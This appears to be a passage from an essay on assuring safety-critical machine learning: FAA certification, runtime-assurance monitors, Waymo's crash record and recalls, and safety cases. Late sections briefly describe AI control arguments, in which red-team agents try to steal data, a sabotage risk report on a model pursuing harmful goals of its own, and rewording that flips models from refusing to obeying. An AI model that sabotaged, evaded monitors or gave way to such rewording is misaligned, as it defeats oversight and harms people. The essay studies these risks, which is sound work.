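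The objection is to the basis of DO-178C. Pai explains that the existing guidelines deliberately require a rigorous process instead of assigning software a failure probability, on the theory that careful work will find and correct the errors. Reviewers can also read ordinary code but not a network, and a developer could follow every step correctly and still produce a poor model.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that it wants applicants to turn into requirements and then demonstrate in the deployed system. The table uses invented examples to apply them to a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the runway's centre line.

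| Characteristic | What the FAA means by it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output matches the expected output in the modelling data | The average difference from the measured distances in the engineers' own pictures |
| Behaviour | The output inside the operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | What the network reports in clear air, and what it reports in fog it was never meant for |
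| Expected error | A statistical measure of error when the model makes predictions | The likely error on pictures from future landings |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is | How sure engineers can be that an estimate is within one metre |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly | How far the estimate moves if the picture gets a little brighter |
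| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Whether there are pictures of every listed runway at every hour of daylight |

The committee's slides for the FAA in effect reply to the objection, though they do not mention it. They call the standard's approach "performance-based", because safety in machine learning means meeting performance thresholds with an accepted amount of error. System-level requirements determine the performance, data quality and development process required, and the severity of a possible failure determines how much evidence developers must produce. According to the slides, a deployed model is software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified.

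"Correct" means something different here from what it meant on the Shuttle, where a single wrong result could show that the software was not error-free. If a requirement allows a network to miss 8 per cent of signs, the network can meet it and still miss a sign in a picture its developers have already seen.

The two sides disagree less than the objection suggests. The committee accepts that developers must measure the model, and the FAA cannot judge the model without some trust in the process. An expected error is only as reliable as the data behind it, and inspectors have to examine how people collected those data to learn whether they are complete and correctly labelled. If the regulators require both kinds of evidence, learned components will have to meet numerical failure targets that aviation has never applied to ordinary software. The FAA's emphasis on the finished model is still the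 better safeguard against a model that is well documented but fails, because good records cannot make up for a bad test result.

Researchers have also tried to connect the two kinds of evidence through a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The University of York's 2021 guidance, AMLAS, describes how to build one in stages for a learned component, and the committee drew on it when developing the standard. AMLAS differs mainly in requiring developers to explain why their evidence supports a claim of safety, whereas under a standard they show that they have met a list of objectives.

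The FAA and NASA are considering another alternative, judging a product by three Overarching Properties. Intent means that the specified behaviour is what people need, correctness means that the product behaves as specified, and innocuity means that any part the specification doesn't require does no unacceptable harm. The FAA-sponsored study *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applied these properties to a hypothetical system that uses cameras and neural networks to line up an aircraft with the runway after touchdown.

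Paul and colleagues assumed the system was at level A, above anything the draft standard allows, to test their arguments on a demanding case. They think the approach is promising, but say it needs more work to be robust and practical across different levels of risk and automation. Their report is research and does not represent FAA policy.

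## The view that conventional software should guard the learned component

The committee writing aviation's machine-learning standard stops at level C, partly because there is no accepted way to show that a network is reliable enough for more dangerous jobs. Some engineers would avoid the question by assuming that the network may do anything, and applying Shuttle-level rigour to a small conventional program placed between it and the controls. In this approach, called runtime assurance, a monitor watches the less trusted component and switches to a safe fallback before that component can cause harm. The monitor and the fallback are ordinary code, so engineers can write requirements for them, inspect and trace every line, and perhaps prove them correct.

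The US Air Force already uses conventional software to guard human pilots. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016 while turning at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

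Nobody had verified the pilot, and the system worked without an explanation of why the pilot was diving. Supporters of runtime assurance want to use the same arrangement with a neural network in the pilot's role.

### From Simplex to an aviation standard

The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and other control researchers proposed in 1998. Sha's slogan for it was "using simplicity to control complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting problem. A programmer has a slow sorting program with a proof that it works, and a fast one that is too complicated to verify. The system lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter anything in it. It then checks that the result is in order, which takes a single pass. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow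 one does the job, so the output is correct however bad the fast program is.

Flight control is harder, because often nobody can say which command is right. Sha's solution is to have the monitor make an easier check, whether the learned controller's proposed command would leave the aircraft in a state from which the fallback could keep it stable. The monitor allows any command that passes, even a poor one. Otherwise it rejects the command and the fallback takes over.

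Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a secondary one derived from the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the secondary one can handle. Both controllers are conventional software, so the 777 is evidence for the architecture but not for using it to guard a neural network.

Later researchers have changed parts of the design. Some systems adjust an unsafe command as little as possible instead of switching controllers. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) retrains the network after the fallback has stepped in, then gives it back control. The paper tests this on a ground rover and an artificial pancreas. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the fallback in advance.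 Its monitor accepts a command only if it has also checked a plan for getting to safety afterwards, and otherwise follows the last plan that passed. In the paper's case study, this prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though the neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

The standards body ASTM International turned the basic design into an aviation standard, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The revised version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, is mainly for uncrewed aircraft. Besides the monitor, switch and fallback, it requires an input manager, which checks incoming data before the other parts use them.

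The monitor and fallback must meet the design assurance level that the network's job would otherwise have required, according to *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues from the standard's working group, including engineers from the FAA and Boeing. If a failure could be catastrophic, the monitor and fallback must meet level A, but the network need not. This approach could therefore allow learned components in jobs that the draft machine-learning standard excludes.

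Runtime assurance also makes the system easier to change. The Shuttle team had to re-verify its software after every change, whereas engineers using runtime assurance can retrain or replace the network without repeating the proof of the guard. This may be the approach's greatest practical attraction, since developers retrain learned systems often. Hobbs and colleagues also point out that the proof gets no harder as the network grows.

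ASTM nevertheless tells designers not to use a guard to make up for a badly designed component. A poor network would constantly trigger the fallback and give the monitor more chances to miss an error.

### The dependability argument

Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of SRI International give the most general argument for guarding in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). They argue that testing alone cannot justify trust in a critical component, and that engineers must also understand how it works and how it fails. Engineers can reach that understanding for conventional software, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore treat learned components as untrusted black boxes and surround them with simpler, better understood systems.

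A later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), is blunter. It says the field is moving towards "safe AI", the attempt to make the model itself trustworthy, when it should move towards "safe use of AI". This conflicts with the regulators' learning assurance.

The two approaches can work together, since a guard limits the harm from errors that learning assurance misses. But if Bloomfield and Rushby are right, even perfect records of data and training would not justify relying on the network alone for a critical job.

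### When the fallback must take over

A monitor that waits for a rule to be broken is too late. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that the rules allow from the smaller set that is safe. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, so its state is allowed, but no brakes can save it. If *A* is the set of allowed states and *S* the safe set inside it, then under the fallback's control:

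*x(t₀) ∈ S ⇒ x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ t₀*

Here *x(t)* is the state of the vehicle at time *t*. A vehicle that starts in *S* stays there, so it never breaks a rule. The size of *S* depends on the fallback, because better brakes make more states safe.

The monitor must switch while the vehicle is still inside *S*, and switching takes time. Suppose a delivery drone is flying at 20 metres per second towards a geofence, a boundary it must not cross, and the fallback can brake at 4 metres per second squared. Braking alone takes 20²/(2 × 4), or 50 metres. If 0.4 seconds pass between the position measurement and the start of braking, the drone covers another 8 metres.

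Even 58 metres is not enough, because the network still has control during the delay and the designers must assume the worst. Write *v* for the speed, *t* for the delay, *b* for the greatest acceleration the network could command and *a* for the fallback's braking. The monitor must switch at a distance of at least:

*d = vt + ½bt² + (v + bt)²/2a*

If the network can accelerate at 4 metres per second squared, the drone travels 8.3 metres during the delay and reaches 21.6 metres per second. It then needs 58.3 metres to stop, for a total of about 67 metres. An engineer who allowed only for braking and set the limit at 50 metres could let the drone fly 17 metres past the fence.

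ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. It also expects them to keep false alarms to an acceptable rate. Allowing for delays calls for a wider margin, which catches more real dangers but also interrupts more harmless flights, and each interruption may carry its own risk.

The standard allows the aircraft to fly only where the guard works. Engineers list the conditions in which each monitor can detect misbehaviour and those in which each fallback can keep the aircraft safe. They then keep only the overlap:

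*D = (D_F1 ∪ D_F2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …)*

*D_F1* is the set of conditions that the first fallback covers, *D_M1* is the set that the first monitor covers, and so on. If the only monitor needs daylight and the only fallback cannot handle strong wind, the aircraft may fly only in daylight when the wind is not strong. Even if the network works well at night, the aircraft is not allowed to fly then because no monitor covers those conditions.

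### Failures that the network and monitor share

Suppose a learned controller makes one unsafe proposal every 10,000 hours, and the monitor misses one unsafe proposal in 1,000. If the two fail independently, and the fallback always works, an unsafe command gets through at a rate of:

*10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour*

Multiplying the failure rates of the network and its monitor gives one failure in 10 million hours, a thousandth of the network's rate alone. But Bloomfield and Rushby call this multiplication "simplistic", because the same difficult situation can make both fail. If the network misses a lorry because the sun is shining into the camera, a monitor that uses the same camera will probably miss it too.

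Let *c* be the share of unsafe proposals that come from an input that also blinds the monitor. The monitor misses all of these, and one in 1,000 of the rest. If *c* is 1 in 100, the rate becomes:

*10⁻⁴ × [0.01 + (0.99 × 0.001)] ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour*

This is about 1.1 failures in a million hours, eleven times the rate under independence. Improving the monitor so that it missed only one in 10,000 of the other proposals would lower the rate only to about 1.01 per million hours. The designers would do better to give the monitor a different sensor.

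Aviation allows about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, so this system would fail a thousand times too often for that use. Measuring *c* is also difficult. At these rates, testers would need a million hours of operation to see 100 unsafe proposals, and on average only one of those would involve a blinded monitor.

How much the guard shares with the learned component depends on the information it needs. A geofence monitor needs only the aircraft's position, which it can get from satellite navigation and inertial sensors without machine learning. A self-driving car's monitor needs the positions of other vehicles and pedestrians, which engineers have no good way to get without a learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such a guard may have to use machine learning. They would make it as different as possible from the main system and add further layers of defence.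 That is sensible, but the guard then contains a component that nobody can assure to Shuttle standards.

### The Shuttle's backup software

NASA faced a similar problem with the Shuttle, whose four primary computers ran identical software and could all fail at once. It addressed this by running Rockwell's separate backup program on a fifth computer. The astronauts acted as the monitor and had a control for choosing whether the primary computers or the backup commanded the vehicle.

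Garman, who was deputy chief of NASA's Spacecraft Software Division, reports that the two companies worked separately, Rockwell in California and IBM in Houston, and that each wrote its own operating system. IBM's let urgent tasks interrupt others, while Rockwell's gave every task a fixed time slot. A programming mistake by one company was therefore unlikely to appear in the other's software.

But both companies worked from the same requirements, used the same programming language and compiler, and wrote for the same type of computer. A wrong requirement or a compiler fault could have affected both programs. The backup also relied on the primary computers to fetch data from the sensors and the crew. If the primary computers failed, the backup could remain ready for only a short time, so astronauts trained to decide quickly whether to switch to it. Once they had switched, they could not switch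 back.

The backup's protection against bad data stopped the first launch attempt. The backup was designed to stop reading any data line on which the primary software fetched data at an unexpected time. An old timing error in the primary software had a 1 in 67 chance of making some fetches early when engineers turned on the first computer. This time some fetches were early, so the backup ignored those lines, and NASA lost two days to an error that would have been harmless in flight. Garman reports that people in the project still argued over whether the backup had made the whole system more reliable, because it had also made the system more complicated.

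A neural network and a conventional fallback differ more than the two Shuttle programs did, because the network is trained rather than written by programmers. The network and fallback are therefore unlikely to contain the same coding mistake. They could still share a wrong requirement or a bad sensor, and the Shuttle's arrangement offered little protection against either.

### Trials with guarded systems

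The F-16 system has saved at least one pilot in real service, but trials with neural networks are more limited. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. Monitors used inertial sensors, vision and GPS to check what the aircraft was doing, and could command it to slow down or stop. Collins Aerospace reports that when engineers simulated a defect in the network, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

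Taxiing suits this approach because a slow aircraft can usually stop. The engineers also chose the defect, so the result shows that the guard can work but not how often it would miss a naturally occurring failure.

Darren Cofer of Collins and his colleagues later flight-tested runtime assurance with a network that avoids other aircraft. An analysis of a Boeing network for the same task shows why such a network might need a guard. Cofer (2023) reports that a mathematical tool confirmed that the network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction. The tool also found a case in which the network did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

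NASA has flown drones with guards designed for autonomous flight over cities. In the tests that Ancel et al. (2024) describe, the guard ran independently of the unassured autopilot, estimated risk during the flight and carried out emergency manoeuvres, either automatically or through the pilot. The tests are useful evidence about the guard, whether or not the autopilot is machine-learned.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes precautions for a more demanding test, in which a network flies an aircraft in formation behind another. The guard has to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a geofence. Under the plan, engineers rehearse every scenario in simulation and test the guard with a scripted controller as well as with the network. They can script the controller to fly towards the other aircraft, so they don't have to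 wait for the network to make a mistake. The plan also sets a minimum altitude to rule out hitting the ground, and a human pilot flies the aircraft into and out of the test area.

These precautions are sensible, but they remove many of the conditions in which a guard might fail. Evidence from a planned two-aircraft formation would not carry over to crowded airspace.

### Guaranteed safe AI

ASTM's guard protects an aircraft from a short list of physical dangers. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose a framework that could extend the idea to general-purpose systems. It has three parts:

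- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For the delivery drone, the world model would contain the equations of motion and the range of possible winds. The specification would require the drone to stay on one side of the fence, and the verifier would do a more general version of the 67-metre calculation. Where certainty is impossible, the proof can instead set a limit on the probability of harm:

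*P(the system violates the specification | world model) ≤ ε*

Here *ε* is the largest acceptable risk. A monitor can apply such a check to each action while the system runs, as in Simplex, or developers can try to prove the property before deployment.

This approach is attractive because the verifier can check an action without relying on the AI system that proposed it. An AI system could even help write the proof, because a small conventional program can check it. But the proof is only as reliable as the world model. Hobbs and colleagues make the same point about ordinary runtime assurance, where the guarantee no longer holds if the real vehicle differs significantly from the equations. Engineers can allow for some error by including a range of winds or sensor readings, and for a drone they can test whether the range is wide enough. A system that advises a government or runs a company would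 need a world model that predicts how people respond, and nobody has one accurate enough to support a strong guarantee. Somebody would also have to define precisely what counts as harm.

Bloomfield and Rushby regard such proposals as speculative, but in 2024 the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to pursue the idea.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a narrower plan for physical machines such as vehicles and robots. To interpret the machine's surroundings, large general-purpose models would help build an explicit description of nearby objects and how they relate to one another. Conventional software could then check that description. A Simplex-style monitor and a verified fallback would protect the machine while it ran.

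This is a research agenda, and its authors list writing the specifications and making the description match reality among the unsolved problems. They warn that sensor noise and unfamiliar conditions will introduce errors into the description, so the monitor could approve an action that is safe according to the description but dangerous on the road.

### Where guarding stops

Runtime assurance needs a safe region that software can check and a fallback that is safe to use. A car's braking system often provides both, because the monitor can calculate the stopping distance and stopping is usually safer than continuing towards a collision. But stopping in the fast lane of a motorway can cause an accident, so the fallback's safety depends on the setting. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to be able to fly. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German Aerospace Center design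 for a cargo drone that ends the flight if the drone crosses its geofence, which is acceptable because the drone is not yet over a populated area.

Conventional software can also check some of the work that people give to language models. For example, it can confirm that a timetable never puts two classes in the same room at the same time. But Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that correctness is hard to specify and check for much of what these models do, such as research and correspondence. A monitor could block a report that contains a forbidden phrase, but it has no calculation, like the one for stopping distance, that would detect a subtle error.

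The obvious fallback is to withhold the answer, which may be safe when someone wants an essay but not when they need urgent medical advice. Checking for errors also would not prevent harm from correct answers, such as working instructions for a weapon.

For open-ended work of this kind, Bloomfield and Rushby expect much of the checking to require more AI. They want these checkers to differ from the systems they monitor and to be demonstrably more reliable. Someone would then have to show that a learned checker is reliable, which is the problem runtime assurance was supposed to avoid.

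## The view that operating evidence should replace proof of correctness

Driverless cars need learned components that a guard written in ordinary code cannot fully check, because a guard that looks for pedestrians must also be learned. Many developers accept that they cannot show such a system to be correct. They argue that they can instead measure how often it hurts people, and that the public should judge it by that rate.

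Doctors already accept this kind of evidence when they prescribe some drugs because patients in trials did better, although nobody fully understands how the drugs work. The Shuttle flew too seldom for its record to measure its software's reliability, but a fleet of driverless taxis covers millions of miles a week, which is enough for its operator to compare its crashes with those of human drivers.

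Waiting for proof also lets human drivers go on injuring people, a problem NASA did not face. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, cites a RAND Corporation model in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Regulators have moved in the same direction. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that United Nations and European Union rules both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, with human driving as the baseline.

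### How a safety case works

A new system has no operating record, so its developers must argue from other evidence that it is safe enough to start operating. They do this in a safety case, a format that British defence and railway rules required long before driverless cars. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) lists the elements of a safety case as a goal, an argument and evidence.

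Suppose a university wants to replace a campus bus with a driverless shuttle. A very short safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The shuttle will injure people no more often than the bus it replaces |
| Conditions | One mapped route, daylight, no snow, at most 20 kilometres per hour, software version 4.2 |
| Supporting claim A | The shuttle stops for anyone who steps into its path |
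| Evidence for A | 5,000 staged crossings on a closed copy of the route, using dummies |
| Supporting claim B | Staff find and correct dangerous faults before anyone is hurt |
| Evidence for B | Fault records from six months with a safety driver aboard |
| Doubt | Every dummy was the size of an adult, and a nursery has just opened beside the route |

Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater. Even if all 5,000 results are correct, they no longer support claim A, so the top claim is unsupported too. The university could repeat the tests with child-sized dummies, move the route or suspend the service.

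UL 4600, a standard that Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, requires this kind of argument for driverless vehicles. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University led the drafting. The standard contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and developers must address each item or give a reason for leaving it out. It also requires an independent assessment, but it sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no design.

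It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether each claim still holds in service. The university might count how often the shuttle brakes late for a pedestrian. A rising count would give the university reason to doubt claim A before anyone was hurt.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has published the most operating evidence. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

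Waymo compares its crashes with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance. It bases the estimate on police crash records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, since crowded districts have more crashes. For injuries of any severity, it also raises the human figure to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report. Waymo's own crash figures come from the reports it must file with the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

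The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published crash reductions. The ranges account for random variation in the number of Waymo crashes but treat the human crash rate as exact.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
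| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The range in the top row is wide because it is based on only three crashes. If a fleet has three crashes in a given distance, its long-run average for that distance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. The count may also be a little low, since Waymo leaves a crash out of this row if it cannot get the police report in time. Two more crashes would lower the reduction only to 91 per cent.

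The bottom row depends more on the correction for unreported crashes. In September 2026 Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury, a figure based on one injured person per crash avoided. Without the correction, about 510 crashes would have been avoided, a reduction of 74 per cent. The correction is reasonable, but it is a national average, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities.

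Waymo's cars also now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. This could lower Waymo's injury figures, because an empty car has nobody inside to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Waymo replies that its figures include people outside the car and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. The airbag figures have fallen by the same 82 per cent, so empty seats cannot explain most of the difference.

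An outside study reached a similar result by another method. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US car insurers, reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate. The researchers had to rely on mileage that Waymo supplied voluntarily. Its competitors do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

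Together these figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people than average human drivers would have on the same streets. The average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a careful driver would be harder to beat. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. Its totals pool many versions of the software, so they do not guarantee that the newest version is as safe as the old ones.

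### How Waymo decides to release software

Waymo predicts the risk of each new version before release, then uses the crash record to check whether its predictions were right. It does not decide whether a version is safe enough from the crash record alone. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's twelve criteria, which cover subjects from cybersecurity to the treatment of pedestrians and cyclists.

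For the collision avoidance criterion, engineers test the software in conflicts that another road user starts, such as a car pulling out. They compare its performance with that of a modeled sober driver who is watching the danger, which is a stricter standard than the average driver in crash statistics. For another criterion, they predict collisions per million miles at each level of severity by combining real collisions with simulations of how near misses could have ended. Other criteria cover compliance with traffic rules and the risk from cars that stop where they shouldn't.

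A named owner reports on each method. A steering committee of senior staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board also limits how many miles the fleet may drive on the new version, in which cities and in what conditions. The new version goes to part of the fleet first, so staff can compare its behaviour with the predictions. These limits reduce the number of people a wrong prediction can hurt, though they do not make the car safer per mile.

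The paper gives no numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues also write that nobody can yet combine all the risks into one figure, so the final decision is partly a matter of judgement. But according to CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company, says it updates its safety case before every safety-relevant release and confirms that the combined, quantified risk from driving behaviour, the vehicle and its operations meets a target. A single number makes a decision easier to audit, but only if the company can estimate every part of it. Waymo's more modest account seems more realistic.

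Much of this would be familiar to the Shuttle team. Waymo writes requirements, attaches tests to them, investigates the root causes of bugs and controls each release. NASA likewise expanded the use of its software in stages, from simulators to a training cockpit and then to flight.

The Shuttle program and Waymo differ in what they do when software fails to meet a requirement. IBM aimed to meet every requirement, although NASA waived some known faults. Waymo's engineers assess the risk from each requirement that has not passed its tests, and track it until it is resolved if they rate the risk above "very low". NASA could also find where its code fell short by comparing it with the specification line by line. Waymo learns how its networks behave mainly by running them, and may discover an unmet requirement only when a car violates it.

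### What earlier testing missed

US drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating Waymo after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars going around a stopped bus, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo told the regulator that it had updated every affected car by 17 November, and it filed a recall in December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, 2026).

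The fix does not seem to have been enough. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) describes a fault that could make a car slow or stop, and so respond to something, but then pass the bus. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March, and NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion.

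Freeway driving led to more recalls. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars because they could drive into closed construction zones, as some had done in San Francisco and Phoenix (ABC13 Houston, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). In November it issued two more recalls on the same day, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. One was for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police gave hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Waymo had no final remedy for the closed-lane problem when it filed, and Hale counts 11 such entries (*Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, 2026).

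Days earlier, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred the company's cars from the state's freeways and called them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* adds that one car had tried to pass a highway patrol vehicle that was deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo said the closed-lane fault had caused no collisions or injuries.

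The crash record would not have revealed these faults. It excludes freeways, and a car that illegally passes a school bus usually hits nobody because no child is crossing at that moment. Waymo's release criteria include obedience to traffic rules, so either the tests omitted the situations that later caused trouble or the company judged the remaining risk acceptable. Outsiders cannot tell which without knowing the targets.

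The reduction in injuries still matters, but the recalls weaken the claim that a low average injury rate is enough. A fleet can injure fewer people overall and still expose a particular group, such as schoolchildren, to a danger that few human drivers would create. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* argues for considering legal, regulatory and ethical questions as well as the technical level of safety. Those questions matter more on a public road than they did for the Shuttle, whose astronauts had agreed to take the risk.

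### Safety cases for general-purpose models

The UK's AI Security Institute and several AI companies have begun to write safety cases for general-purpose models. They have less operating evidence than a driverless taxi company, which can divide crashes by miles and compare the result with human drivers. Nobody has a similar rate for the harms that worry these organizations most, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and a long period without a known disaster is weak evidence about such a rare event.

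In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), Joshua Clymer and three colleagues sort the possible arguments for an AI system's safety into four types. A developer can claim that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls around it would prevent one, that it would behave well even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

The simplest claim to test is that a model is unable to do something. In 2024 Arthur Goemans and colleagues, several of them at the institute, published a template for arguing that a model cannot give meaningful help to cyberattackers. Developers list the ways the model might help, choose test tasks to represent each one, and show that the model does badly on them. The obvious objection is that the testers may have failed to bring out the model's full ability. Even a sound argument of this type stops applying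 when a more capable model arrives.

Control arguments are closer to runtime assurance, because they assume that the model may be hostile. In a 2025 sketch by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, a hypothetical company uses an AI agent for internal work. A red team builds versions of the agent that try to steal data, and the company measures how often its safeguards catch them. The result applies to the real agent only if the red team attacks at least as well as the agent could and the safeguards work as well in use as they did in the test.

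By 2026 developers had also applied such arguments to models in use. Anthropic's 2025 pilot sabotage risk report assessed the risk that its Claude Opus 4 model would act on harmful goals of its own and contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible, and METR, an outside evaluator, reviewed the argument. Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Much of the other work still consists of templates. Tan cites a reusable set for AI systems, with seven families of evidence, that Lee and colleagues proposed that year.

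A "very low" failure rate is hard to check without a number. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) point out that no major regulatory framework for AI specifies an acceptable failure rate. They want a public authority to set one for a defined range of inputs, and testers then to calculate an upper limit on the system's actual rate. This would separate the political decision about what rate is acceptable from the measurement of the system.

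However, Levy and Perl's method measures failures under random changes to the input and excludes deliberate attacks. People who misuse a chatbot choose their words to get past its safeguards. Levy and Perl themselves cite a finding that small changes of wording made leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time. A safety case that relies on a model's refusals in one set of tests could therefore be wrong about how the model will respond in the next.

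### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, who led the National Research Council's review of the Shuttle software, objects to how people write safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She proposes that analysts start from the accidents they want to prevent and look for ways the system could cause them. She also found little careful research on whether safety cases work.

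The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod supports her. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case, finished the year before, had missed the danger. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for decades, so operating experience had encouraged the bias. Feynman had made the same complaint about NASA after the Challenger accident.

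Supporters of safety cases reply that authors can make the search for defeaters part of writing the case. Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method requires authors to look for doubts, record them, and either answer each one or openly accept what remains. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a separate team write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. That team's adversarial role would resemble that of IBM's verification group.

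These methods are better than a case that lists only favourable evidence, but they depend on who does the searching. Waymo's own staff sit at all three levels of its release process. The company has also brought in outside auditors, and CleanTechnica (2025) describes a review of its safety case and its remote assistance for cars in difficulty. However, an auditor can confirm that a company follows a sensible process and still miss a situation in which a car will go wrong.

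People outside the company supplied important evidence about the school buses. Besides the Atlanta video, Austin's schools recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's reported six, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). The schools did not need access to the software or the safety case, because anyone watching could see that the cars should have stopped.

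## The view that missing specifications and scale rule it out

Schools could report Waymo's cars because the law says when a driver must stop for a school bus. For much of the work people give to learned systems, nobody has written a rule that separates right from wrong. Some software engineers conclude that Shuttle-style assurance cannot work on such systems, however much care or money their developers spend. No single author makes the whole case, but put together it runs as follows:

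1. Shuttle-style assurance compares a program with a specification.
2. Developers use learning for tasks where nobody can write a specification.
3. Nothing in a network's weights corresponds to a particular requirement, so engineers cannot check the network part by part.
4. The possible inputs and the weights are too numerous for anyone to examine them all.
5. The methods therefore have nothing to work on.

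### Parnas and missile defence

The argument about missing specifications is older than modern machine learning. In 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative needed software that could detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys and aim weapons at the warheads, with little time for people to intervene. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on software for military aircraft, joined a panel advising on the programme. He resigned in June 1985 and explained why in eight essays, published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

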